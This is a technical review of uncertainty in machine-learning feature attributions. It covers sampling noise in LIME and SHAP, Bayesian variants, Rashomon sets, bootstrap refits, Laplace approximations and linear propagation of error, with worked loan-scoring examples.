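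*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) first fits a simple function, such as a set of decision trees, to the model's sampled outputs. It computes that function's Shapley values exactly and uses sampling only to correct for the difference between the function and the model. The variance then depends on the function's error in fitting the model, which can be much smaller than the variation in the model's outputs. Across eight datasets, the method's error was up to 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling and up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. With few samples, however, the trees fit poorly and the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP.

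### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put an interval around each attribution from a single run. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, their versions of LIME and KernelSHAP, treat the linear fit as a Bayesian regression. For a variation z of the input, they assume

f(z) = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z)).

Here φ contains the attributions, π(z) is the weight of the variation, and ε is the difference between the linear function and the model's output. Dividing by the weight allows larger errors for distant variations. The method's prior gives the attributions a mean of zero and variance σ², with almost no assumptions about σ².

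With the variations in a matrix Z, their weights in a diagonal matrix Π and the model's outputs in Y, the updated distribution of φ for a given σ² is a bell curve with

mean φ̂ = V ZᵀΠY and covariance σ²V, where V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹.

The Bayesian calculation gives the same mean as the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP result and adds a credible interval, a range that contains the attribution with a stated probability if the assumptions hold. Slack and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. For one defendant, the intervals from 100 variations overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, but 2,000 variations made the leading feature clear.

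The intervals also show how many more variations a user needs. If each feature is present in a random half of N variations, the variance of an attribution is about 4s²/(π̄N), where s² is the average weighted squared miss and π̄ the average weight. After S initial variations, the number still needed for a 95% interval of ±W is

G = 4s² / [π̄ (W/1.96)²] − S.

If 200 initial variations give s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.02 needs about 570 more variations, and ±0.01 needs about 2,870 more. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but their derivation sets W/1.96 equal to the standard deviation, so W is half the full width. Entering the full width would give only a quarter of the variations needed. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 variations, depending on the image and the precision required, so no single default suits all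 of them.

To test the intervals, the researchers computed them from 100 variations and checked how often they contained the value obtained from 10,000. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. Over 13 sets of tabular data and images, BayesLIME's coverage was between 91.4% and 97.2%, with an average of 95.2%. BayesSHAP's was between 87.9% and 98.4%, with an average of 93.3%. Both of its results on tabular data were below 90%, so those intervals missed the value about twice as often as they should. Strong assumptions about σ² can lower coverage further. One such setting reduced BayesLIME's coverage to 72.2% on images of one digit. The value from 10,000 variations still comes from LIME or KernelSHAP, so the test measures only whether the intervals cover sampling error.

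Slack and colleagues also propose focused sampling, which queries the model mostly on variations whose outputs the current fit predicts with the least certainty. On images of French bulldogs, focused sampling came within a set distance of the 10,000-variation result after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. Its explanations were also 53% more stable on average when the input changed slightly. Since the Bayesian mean equals the ordinary result, the improvement probably comes from the choice of variations. Some of LIME's apparent lack of robustness may therefore be sampling noise, because neighbouring inputs get different random draws.

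### Using prior knowledge

BayLIME, the method from Zhao and colleagues, uses a similar Bayesian regression for another purpose. BayesLIME starts from a deliberately weak prior so as to measure the noise. BayLIME reduces the noise by combining the new variations with earlier knowledge about which features matter. With one feature and equal weights, the result is approximately

[λ / (λ + αwn)] × prior value + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] × LIME's estimate,

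where n is the number of new variations, w their weight, α their precision and λ the strength of the prior. If αw = 1 and λ = 300, the prior counts as much as 300 variations. With 100 new ones it gets three quarters of the weight, so the standard deviation between runs falls to a quarter of LIME's. But if the prior value is too high by 0.2, the result is too high by 0.15 on average, and that error will recur on every run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad". Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME.

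One experiment compared LIME and BayLIME on networks that attackers had trained to misclassify any image with a small trigger pattern, so the region a correct explanation should highlight was known. BayLIME's prior came from a tool that tries to locate such triggers. For one attack, the tool's guess was near the trigger but didn't overlap it, yet the overlap between explanation and trigger still rose from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME. For another attack, it rose from 0.599 to 0.637. These gains are small, but they show that an imperfect prior can improve accuracy as well as repeatability.

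### Comparing explainers and models

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP, BayesLIME and CXPlain, which trains a separate model to produce attributions. They ran each explainer 100 times on the same inputs and neural network. One dataset had 768 medical records with eight features for predicting diabetes, and the other had 200,000 synthetic records with 100 features. In the table, rank disagreement is 0 if every run ranks the features identically and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common.

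| Explainer | Diabetes: standard deviation | Diabetes: rank disagreement | Synthetic: standard deviation | Synthetic: rank disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.160 | 0.004 | 0.569 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.011 | 0.058 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.991 |
| BayesLIME | 0.031 | 0.862 | 0.088 | 0.971 |
| CXPlain | 0.048 | 0.546 | 0.001 | 0.069 |

No explainer was the most repeatable on both datasets. KernelSHAP came first on the diabetes data, but its result on the synthetic data is so large that the regression must have failed numerically. BayesLIME did surprisingly poorly. With the same variations and settings, its mean would equal LIME's, so the settings probably differed. The two measures can disagree. On the synthetic data, LIME's standard deviation was tiny, yet its rankings varied a lot, most likely because many of the 100 features had nearly equal attributions.

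Important features had no less noise than unimportant ones. The average correlation between a feature's attribution and its uncertainty was 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the synthetic data. This agrees with Slack and colleagues' formula, in which the variance depends on the overall misfit and the number of variations and is about the same for every feature.

Madaan and colleagues also kept the explainer fixed and changed the model. LIME's explanations varied most for a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary and least for small neural networks. To measure complexity, they counted the points on a model's decision boundary that were almost as close to the input as the nearest one. The count averaged 3.7 for logistic regression and 29.8 for the curved support vector machine. Across five models on the diabetes data, the correlation between average count and uncertainty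 was 0.836. With only five models, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.99, so the experiment alone is weak evidence that uncertainty rises with complexity.

The regression formula gives a better reason to expect the pattern, because a model that curves more near the input leaves larger errors in the fit, which make the attributions noisier. When Slack and colleagues ran LIME 1,000 times on two artificial functions, the results varied more on the curved function than on the straight one, and the interval from a single BayesLIME run was also wider on the curved function. The uncertainty depends on how the model behaves around the particular input, so it can vary within one model. Madaan and colleagues found a group of inputs to a single model with almost no uncertainty, usually those with one clearly nearest stretch of decision boundary.

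### More than a computing cost

More queries reduce the error, but they can take a long time. LIME's running time grows in proportion to the number of variations, so if explaining one image takes 20 seconds with 100 variations, it takes more than half an hour with 10,000.

More samples also can't correct errors in what the explainer is sampling. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses Shapley values to rank and prune pieces of context, and it replaces the true value function v with a trained approximation that is never off by more than ε. With M random orders and n pieces, every estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

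B √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M) + 2ε

of the true Shapley value, where B limits the size of a single contribution. Take n = 10, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05. Going from 100 to 10,000 orders reduces the sampling term from 0.35 to 0.035, while the other term stays at 0.1.

In LIME, the corresponding error is a bias that arises when the linear function fits the model badly. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, and LIME weights all four combinations equally. The best linear fit gives both features a coefficient of zero. With unlimited sampling, LIME would report 0 ± 0 for each, although removing either feature from an input that has both changes the output from 0 to 1. Slack and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of variations grows, the intervals around the attributions shrink to zero, while the estimated error of the linear fit converges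 to the linear function's bias.

BayesLIME therefore scores the fit separately from the attributions. In a study with 31 participants, the researchers hid the parts of handwritten digits that the explanations marked as most important and asked people to name the digit. People were wrong 30.7% of the time with explanations chosen by BayesLIME's score, and 25.7% of the time with those chosen by LIME's own measure of fit. The higher error rate suggests that the explanations chosen by BayesLIME's score marked more informative parts of the digits, though people may rely on different parts than the network does.

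## Uncertainty from the trained model

TreeSHAP returns the same values every time it runs on a given model, but retraining the model can change them. Two models with about the same accuracy can have different explanations for the same prediction. This happens most easily when two features carry nearly the same information.

Suppose the bank adds rent to its model, and rent has a correlation of 0.99 with income. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the average, so the income weight of 0.5 points per thousand euros becomes 7.5 points per standard deviation. The refused applicant is 1.07 standard deviations below average on income, and we assume the same for rent. Model A below is the true relationship, and individual grades still scatter around it by 20 points.

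| Model | Weight on income | Weight on rent | Income's contribution | Rent's contribution | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 400.0 |
| B | 3.75 | 3.75 | −4 | −4 | 400.3 |
| C | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | −8 | 401.1 |
| D | 15 | −7.5 | −16 | +8 | 401.1 |

All four models give this applicant a grade of 50. Their errors differ by less than 0.3%, because moving weight from income to rent changes a prediction only when the two features disagree, and they rarely do. A model can divide the 8 points between income and rent in any proportion, even with opposite signs.

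### Three causes of disagreement

A different training sample could have led the model to divide the contribution differently between income and rent. When two features have correlation ρ, the standard error of each least-squares weight is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. Here that factor is 7.1, so with 400 borrowers the standard error of income's contribution rises from 1.1 points to 7.6. The combined contribution of income and rent still has a standard error of 1.1 points.

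Neural networks start from random weights and see the training data in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different models, whereas least squares has one solution for a given dataset. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five small networks on 1,000 points with four features. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.75 and played exactly symmetric roles in the true function. The networks' typical test errors were between 0.47 and 0.62, against a standard deviation of 4.91 in the target. At a point where the two features should have received equal credit, the second feature ranked above the first in four networks and below it in the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error.

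The third cause remains even with the data and seed fixed, because the training algorithm returns one model and passes over others that fit almost equally well. These make up the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a tolerance ε,

Rashomon set = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}.

If the bank accepts any model whose mean squared error is at most 1% above the lowest, income's contribution can be anywhere from about −23 to +7. With 40,000 borrowers, the standard error would fall to about 0.8, but this range would stay the same at the same tolerance. More data can justify a smaller tolerance, but the bank would still have to choose one.

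### Explaining one model or learning about the world

An explanation's purpose determines whether its error bars should include such variation, as it does for sampling error. If the bank used model A to refuse the loan, rent played no part in the decision, so reporting an average of A and C would be wrong. In that case, the error bars should include only explainer variability.

A researcher who wants to know whether income or rent predicts repayment has no reason to prefer model A to model B just because the bank deployed A. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that mistaken conclusions about a variable's importance have caused confusion and accusations of racial bias in fields such as criminal justice, and it attributes part of the problem to measuring importance on a single model. An applicant who plans to reapply next year is an in-between case, because they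 need advice that will still hold after the bank retrains its model.

Christoph Molnar and co-authors worked out what the researcher's aim requires for partial dependence plots and for permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values increases a model's error. As *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* restates their argument, the error of such an estimate consists of bias and learner variance, the variance across the models that the learning process could produce. An interval computed from one fitted model omits the learner variance. The bank's linear model is an extreme case. The slope of its partial dependence curve for income equals the income weight, whichever borrowers the explainer averages over. An interval for the slope computed by redrawing those borrowers would therefore have zero width, even though another training sample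 could easily have given a different slope.

The remedy is to refit the model k times and build an interval around the average result, using a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way with five refits and 2.14 with fifteen. The interval is for the learning process's average result, so it does not account for the bias.

### Bootstrap refits and RoSHAP

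The bootstrap simulates collecting new data by drawing records from the dataset at random, with replacement, until the resample is as large as the original. Each resample contains about 63% of the original records, some of them more than once. The user refits the model on every resample, and the spread of the explanations approximates how much they would vary across training samples. If the seed is fixed, this spread leaves out the randomness of training. It also leaves out most of the Rashomon set, because each refit returns only one model. Each resample requires a full training run, which is usually practical for tree models but rarely for large networks.

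Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, use the bootstrap to rank features. In each run they refit the model, compute SHAP values for the records left out of the resample, and add up the absolute values for each feature. They then score the feature by

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m² / s,

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals, and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature that is active in every run, with m = 10 and s = 2, scores 50. If s were 5, it would score 20.

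Xiang and colleagues also prove that the distribution of a feature's total approaches a bell curve as the number of records grows. A mean and a standard deviation then describe it well enough, and ten runs might suffice instead of a thousand. The proof assumes that the SHAP values of different records are independent and that no small group of records dominates the total. The researchers found that the second assumption fails on the Golub leukaemia data, which has only 72 patients, so they estimated the shape of the distribution directly.

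The independence assumption is a more general problem, because all the records in a run share one refitted model. Suppose a tree model uses either income or rent, whichever splits the resample slightly better, so that income's total is 10 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest, and rent's is the reverse. Neither distribution resembles a bell curve, and adding more borrowers would not change that. Income and rent would each score 0.5 × 10² / 5 = 10. A third feature with a mean total of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 would score 25 and rank above both, although income and rent together contribute twice as much in every run. RoSHAP therefore lowers a feature's score when it has a close substitute. That may suit someone choosing a gene to test in the lab, but it is misleading about what the model depends on.

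In the paper's simulation, 10 of 1,000 features carried a signal, and an XGBoost model (a set of boosted decision trees) learned from 600 records. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten signals in the top 12, and the lowest-ranked signal came 85th. With 10 runs, it also ranked eight in the top 12, but the lowest came 317th. SHAP on a single train-test split ranked five in the top 12 and assigned no importance to four, including the strongest. The simulation shows the benefit of repeated runs more clearly than the benefit of the RoSHAP score, because it doesn't include a ranking by average SHAP value over the same 1,000 runs.

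The results on real data are mixed. On the Golub data, three train-test splits all gave perfect classification but different leading genes. After 500 bootstrap runs, only about eight of the 7,129 gene measurements still contributed noticeably, and models built on RoSHAP's selection classified well. On a dataset of 6,598 molecular shapes, RoSHAP's selection did about as well as those of the simpler methods, probably because many features there are about equally useful. Xiang and colleagues also retrained an image classifier 50 times. For a photograph of a ship that most of the classifiers recognised, the highest attribution was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. They leave model-level randomness to future work.

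### Ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data with different seeds, so it measures the effect of the seed but not of the sample. The networks can reach solutions that are far apart, so training an ensemble is a rough way to explore the Rashomon set. However, Laberge and colleagues warn that independently trained models may understate the range of the set, because ordinary training does not search for its extremes. An ensemble of five requires five training runs and five times as much computation for every explanation.

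Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. If it is left on afterward, each repeat of the explanation calculation uses a different thinned network, so the results vary. This needs no further training if the network already uses dropout. But the spread of the results depends on the chosen dropout rate, and all the thinned networks come from one set of trained weights. The spread is therefore a substitute for the variation between networks trained on different samples or with different seeds, and a user cannot assume that the two are the same size.

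The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained model. It measures how sharply the training error rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values θ̂, and it treats the plausible parameters as a bell curve,

θ ~ N(θ̂, (H + λI)⁻¹),

where H contains the curvature of the training error and λ is the strength of a prior that keeps the parameters from straying too far. In the bank's original model, the curvature for the income weight is 400 × 15² / 20² = 225. With a negligible λ, the standard deviation is 1/√225 = 0.067, which equals the standard error from least squares. For a linear model, the method thus gives the effect of another sample without any refitting. For a neural network, it describes only the surroundings of one solution and misses those that other seeds would have found.

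The settings can matter a lot when features are correlated. With rent in the model, the error hardly rises when weight moves from income to rent, and the full matrix H correctly gives income's contribution a standard deviation of 7.6. Setting λ to only 0.01 (with the features measured in standard deviations) reduces this to 5.4. Keeping only the diagonal of H, a common shortcut for large networks, reduces it to 1.1, because the diagonal leaves out how errors in the two weights can offset each other.

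In their paper on deployed classifiers, Chen and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to an already trained classifier of power disturbances. One version varies all 164,464 parameters and uses a diagonal covariance matrix. Others vary only the 2,064 parameters of the last layer, so the rest of the network has to process each recording and its 73 partly covered copies only once. They drew 100 sets of parameters, computed an occlusion map for each, and took the 5% quantile at every point. The table compares the resulting maps with those of the single network on 3,000 test recordings and gives the time for one explanation on eight processor cores.

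| Source of the models | Preparation after the first network | Seconds per explanation | Share of relevance inside the disturbance | Overlap with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | None | 0.13 | 0.641 | 0.678 |
| Five-network ensemble | Four more training runs | 0.59 | 0.667 | 0.671 |
| Dropout added after training | None | 10.5 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| Laplace, all parameters | 63 minutes | 27.7 | 0.656 | 0.643 |
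| Laplace, last layer (block approximation of H) | 36 seconds | 0.11 | 0.650 | 0.655 |

On average, every method put slightly more of the relevance inside the disturbance, and all except the ensemble significantly reduced the overlap. Some disturbance types showed larger changes, in both directions. With all parameters varied, the share inside the disturbance rose from 0.437 to 0.627 for swells but fell from 0.125 to 0.078 for interruptions. A separate network trained with dropout reached a share of 0.683, but it already had 0.670 with dropout switched off, so most of its lead over the original network came from the change of network.

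The Laplace samples disagreed far more than the separately trained networks. Predictive entropy, which is zero when a classifier puts all its probability on one class, averaged 0.021 for the ensemble and 0.716 for the Laplace version that varied all parameters, although both were more than 99% accurate. Chen and colleagues chose λ by a rule that favors good predictions on simulated recordings kept out of training and high entropy on pure noise. Replacing this rule with another standard one raised the entropy of one last-layer version from 0.409 to 1.468, while its accuracy stayed at 99.33%. Accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between settings that imply very different amounts of uncertainty.

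The explanations were correspondingly uncertain. Each map's values ranged from 0 to 1. With all parameters varied, the average gap between the 5% and 95% quantiles was 0.83 even on clean recordings, and adding noise until accuracy fell to 15% widened it only to 0.93. Part of this width may come from rescaling each map separately, but an engineer can learn little about any single point from a band that covers most of the scale.

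The 5% quantile maps were also less faithful to the deployed network. On 150 recordings, the researchers deleted the most relevant parts first, according to each map, and tracked the network's probability for its original prediction. A more faithful map makes the probability fall sooner, which gives a smaller area under the curve. The area was 0.309 for the single network's own map and 0.327 for the quantile map, a small but statistically significant difference. The network's own map is therefore the better choice for an engineer who wants to know why this network raised an alarm.

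### Resampling the trees of one forest

A random forest already contains many models, because it averages decision trees grown on different resamples. *UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel et al., 2025) uses those trees to avoid retraining. It gives each tree a weight based on its accuracy on records it was not trained on, draws random variations of the weights from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of proportions), and computes SHAP values for each reweighted selection of trees.

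They tested this on hospital records from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, with a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether a stay would be short, medium or long. The three most important features were the numbers of transfers, clinical notes and flags for possible discharge. Their SHAP values had standard deviations between 0.065 and 0.148. Across features, importance and uncertainty had correlations of 0.84, 0.89 and 0.69 for the three lengths of stay. Madaan and colleagues had found almost no relationship between importance and the explainer's sampling noise. The relationship appears across trees because a feature that no tree uses has an attribution of zero in all of them, while an important feature can strongly affect one tree's prediction and be absent from another tree.

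The size of these standard deviations is hard to interpret because much of it may come from disagreement between trees that the deployed forest averages out. If the weights sum to 1, as the paper describes, a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5 means that a typical draw puts most of its weight on one or two trees. The selections then vary about 80% as much as single trees do. Rebuilding the whole forest on the same data would change its average by only about a tenth as much as single trees vary, because it averages 100 of them. Dubey and colleagues recommend considering retraining when the standard deviation reaches 0.1, which eight of their nine values do.

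Their division of the variance also has problems. They call the variance between trees trained on fixed data aleatoric, although it comes from randomness in training, not from noise in patients' outcomes. They then subtract an "entanglement" term from the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, but by the law of total variance those two parts should already add up to the total. Their algorithm also computes the term as the covariance between a mean and a variance, which has different units from a variance and so can't be subtracted from one. The three components therefore don't add up to the total, though the spread across trees may still be useful as a warning.

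*UbiQVision* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to SHAP maps for medical images from pathology, ophthalmology and radiology. It combines Dirichlet sampling with Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns each claim a belief, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a plausibility, the share that does not contradict it. If 60 of 100 sampled maps mark a patch as relevant, 30 mark it as irrelevant and 10 are unclear, the belief that it is relevant is 0.6 and the plausibility is 0.7. The gap between the two is the share of undecided evidence, which a standard deviation does not separate from conflicting evidence. If every map is clearly for or against, both numbers equal the proportion of maps that support the claim.

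### Reporting what good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues prefer to report only the statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. They rank one feature above another only if it ranks higher in every one of these models, and otherwise leave the two unranked, which produces a partial order. In their example with five networks, the two symmetric features are unranked relative to each other, but both rank above the third feature, which ranks above the fourth. Averaging the networks' attributions gives the symmetric features 4.65 and 3.90, which suggests a difference that does not exist. The partial order may omit rankings that the average attributions give, but it never reverses them.

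The bank can use the same principle to report something useful. At a 1% tolerance, income's contribution is positive in some good models and negative in others, but in all of them income and rent together lowered the grade by between about 6 and 10 points. However, a single unusual model can rule out a statement that thousands of others support. A larger tolerance admits more such models, and if it is large enough, the bank has nothing left to report.

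The Rashomon set also depends on the training sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) took 500 bootstrap resamples of a dataset with 124 records and found all the good sparse decision trees for each. The number of good trees per resample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, so some of them didn't rely on it, while in another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them did.

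Their remedy combines both sources of variation. For each resample, they find the share of good models in which a variable's importance is at most k, then average that share over all resamples. Repeating this for every k gives a full distribution of the variable's importance. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. Each good model within a resample also counts equally, so rent looks more important if the class contains many near-copies of a tree that uses it.

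On four simulated problems, the method separated all the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones, as did four simpler methods. Its intervals were more repeatable across 50 fresh datasets from each noisy problem, with a median overlap of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for methods that use the Rashomon set of a single dataset. Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, came first, with a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero. The range of its importance over the good trees, however, included zero in 96.2% of the resamples. The two results are compatible, because the range includes zero if even one good tree does not rely on the gene. The 78.4% is therefore evidence that the gene is useful to most good trees, but it is far from showing that HIV activity depends on the gene.

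Donnelly and colleagues could compute the full set only for decision trees, linear models and their close relatives. The partial orders cover some other classes, including random forests and kernel ridge regression, a smooth form of curve fitting. Neither method can yet examine every good neural network, so users have to rely on a sample, and the agreement they find may disappear when someone trains another model.

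## Calculating propagation by linear approximation and by simulation

Refitting a model or sampling many versions of it shows how much its explanations vary, but this requires computing a separate explanation for each version. When the errors in the input or the model's weights are small and of known size, a formula based on derivatives can estimate the variation from a single model. The formula works well for some explainers but gives zero or a very inaccurate estimate for others, for reasons that a model with two features can illustrate.

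### The first-order formula

Let e(x) be the list of m attributions for an input x. Let J be the table of its derivatives, called the Jacobian, in which row i and column j hold the rate at which attribution i changes as feature j changes. For a small error Δx in the input,

e(x + Δx) ≈ e(x) + J Δx.

The first term on the right is constant, so only J Δx varies. If the errors average zero and have covariance matrix Σ, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere, the covariance of J Δx is the average of J Δx Δxᵀ Jᵀ. Since J is fixed, this gives

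Cov(e) ≈ J Σ Jᵀ.

When the weights are uncertain, J contains the derivatives with respect to the weights, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Chiaburu and colleagues derive both versions. The formula is standard in the science of measurement, and a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2011) gives it for measurements with several outputs.

At the bank, income's attribution is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average income. Its derivative is −16 with respect to the weight and 0.5 with respect to the applicant's income. With the same independent errors as before (0.067 in the weight and 2 in the stated income), the variance is

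(−16)² × 0.067² + 0.5² × 2² ≈ 2.14.

The standard deviation is about 1.46 points. An exact calculation adds 0.067² × 2² = 0.018 to the variance because it includes the product of the two errors. The linear formula omits this product, which hardly matters while the errors are small.

Leaving the covariances out of Σ can cause a much larger error. In the bank's model with both income and rent, the errors of the two weights almost cancel, so the combined contribution has a standard error of only 1.1 points. If the covariances were set to zero, the formula would combine the separate standard errors of 7.6 points into √(7.6² + 7.6²) ≈ 10.7 points.

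### Simulation and its cost

Monte Carlo simulation needs no derivatives. The user draws many inputs (or sets of weights) from the assumed distribution, runs the explainer on each, and computes the covariance of the results. The results also show the shape of the explanation distribution, whereas the linear approximation gives only its covariance.

JCGM (2008), an earlier guide from the same committee, compares what the two methods assume. If the function is linear, the formula needs no conditions at all. Otherwise the function must have continuous derivatives near the input, and the terms that the approximation drops must be negligible. Simulation requires only that the function be continuous. (Even with jumps, a simulated variance converges to the right value as long as that value is finite.)

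Linear approximation can be inaccurate even for a smooth explanation, because the terms it drops may not be negligible. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x³/3 is x², which has a slope of zero at x = 0, so the approximation gives a variance of zero there. Under normal noise with standard deviation σ, the true variance is 2σ⁴, or 0.125 when σ = 0.5.

Which method takes less computation depends on the number of inputs. One way to obtain J is to nudge each input in turn and rerun the explainer, which takes ten runs for a car described by nine features and 2,353 for a 28 × 28 pixel image with three colour channels. Once J is known, the forecast for any noise level takes almost no further computation. Simulation needs a new batch of runs for each noise level, but the batch doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs.

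With 100 draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%. The ends of an interval are harder to estimate. For a 95% interval, JCGM suggests at least 200,000 draws. If each run takes a lot of computation, it suggests using 50 to 100 draws and assuming the results are normally distributed.

### Testing the formula on five explainers

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the two methods on two small neural networks. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other predicted the fuel economy of cars from the nine features of the Auto MPG dataset. The five explainers were gradient maps, gradient times input, occlusion, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along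 a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its input and baseline values.

The researchers added independent normal noise to every input number, with ten standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5. In separate runs they added the noise to the weights of the network's last layer only, which meant 640 weights for the digit classifier and 64 for the car model. They summarised each covariance matrix Σₑ as the Mean Uncertainty in the Explanation:

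MUE = Tr(Σₑ) / (m ‖e(x)‖²).

The trace, Tr(Σₑ), is the sum of the attributions' variances, and ‖e(x)‖² is the sum of the squared attributions without noise. Dividing the trace by ‖e(x)‖² makes explainers with different scales comparable. But ‖e(x)‖² already grows with the number of features, so also dividing by m makes images look more certain than tables. If every attribution has a standard deviation equal to 10% of its size, the MUE is 0.01/9 = 0.0011 for a car and 0.01/784 = 0.000013 for a digit. The MUE is therefore better for comparing explainers on one dataset than for comparing datasets.

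The results, averaged over ten examples from each dataset, fell into three groups.

| Explainer | Input noise, cars | Input noise, digits | Last-layer weight noise, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Zero variance | Plateau | Agreement |
| Guided backpropagation | Zero variance | Plateau | Agreement |
| Gradient times input | Agreement | Plateau | Agreement |
| Integrated gradients | Agreement | Plateau | Agreement |
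| Occlusion | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement |

Where the methods agreed, the simulated variance rose in proportion to σ², as the formula predicts. In the zero-variance cases, small noise left the explanation unchanged, and the formula also gave a variance of zero. On the plateau, the simulated variance was about as high at the smallest noise levels as at much larger ones.

The agreement under weight noise is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. Before any conversion to probabilities, a network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden units, f(x) = Σ wⱼhⱼ(x), plus a constant. Its gradient is Σ wⱼ∇hⱼ(x), and changing the last layer's weights doesn't change any hⱼ. The gradient is therefore exactly linear in those weights, as are gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion. This made agreement almost guaranteed for the car model, and also for the digit classifier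 if the explainer used its scores before their conversion to probabilities.

In a later experiment that also disturbed deeper layers, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) compared each feature's forecast variance with its variance over repeated random passes through the network. Agreement was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two patterns match apart from overall size and 0 when they have nothing in common. For gradient times input on MNIST, the similarity was 0.993 when the random passes deleted only last-layer weights and 0.083 when they switched off units in all the fully connected layers. For integrated gradients it fell from 0.992 to 0.548, and for layer-wise relevance propagation only from 0.980 to 0.949.

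These drops don't isolate the effect of depth, because deleting weights and switching off units are different disturbances. Schiller and colleagues note that many of the MNIST forecasts were zero at every pixel, which may have lowered the scores. The formula also assumes small changes, but switching off a very active unit is a large one.

The original study is also limited by its two small networks and its ten examples per dataset, which are too few to estimate reliably how often each outcome occurs. It assumes independent normal noise, which excludes correlated errors in neighbouring pixels, skewed errors and rare large ones. It also leaves out the explainer's own randomness. Chiaburu and colleagues did see plateaus with LIME and KernelSHAP, but they attribute these to the methods' sampling noise, which doesn't depend on the noise in the input.

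### One unit, three outcomes

Most of the study's results can be reproduced by hand with a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), the building block of many neural networks. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Take

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1).

The unit is on where x₁ + 2x₂ is greater than 1, and the gradient there is (1, 2). The unit is off where the sum is less than 1, and the gradient there is (0, 0). The output has a kink along the line between the two regions, where it is continuous but its gradient changes abruptly.

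At the input (1, 1), the unit is on and the kink is 0.89 away. Gradient times input is (x₁, 2x₂), so J is diagonal with entries 1 and 2. The formula gives variances of σ² and 4σ², a total of 5σ², and simulation gives about the same values when the noise is small. The plain gradient is (1, 2) everywhere nearby, so its Jacobian is zero, and its variance is too if we ignore the tiny chance that noise carries the input across the kink.

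The input (1, 0) lies exactly on the kink. Any noise turns the unit on in half of the draws, so the gradient is (1, 2) or (0, 0) with equal probability. The gradient's first component has a variance of 0.25 and its second has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 1.25 at every noise level. The table gives the total variance for both inputs. Occlusion here uses zero as its neutral value.

| Explanation | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 |
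|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input at (1, 1) | 0.000005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at (1, 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gradient times input at (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.287 |
| Occlusion at (1, 0) | 0.0000032 | 0.00032 | 0.032 |

Occlusion has no plateau, even on the kink, because it subtracts one output from another and the outputs are continuous. This is consistent with the study, in which occlusion was the only explainer to match the formula everywhere.

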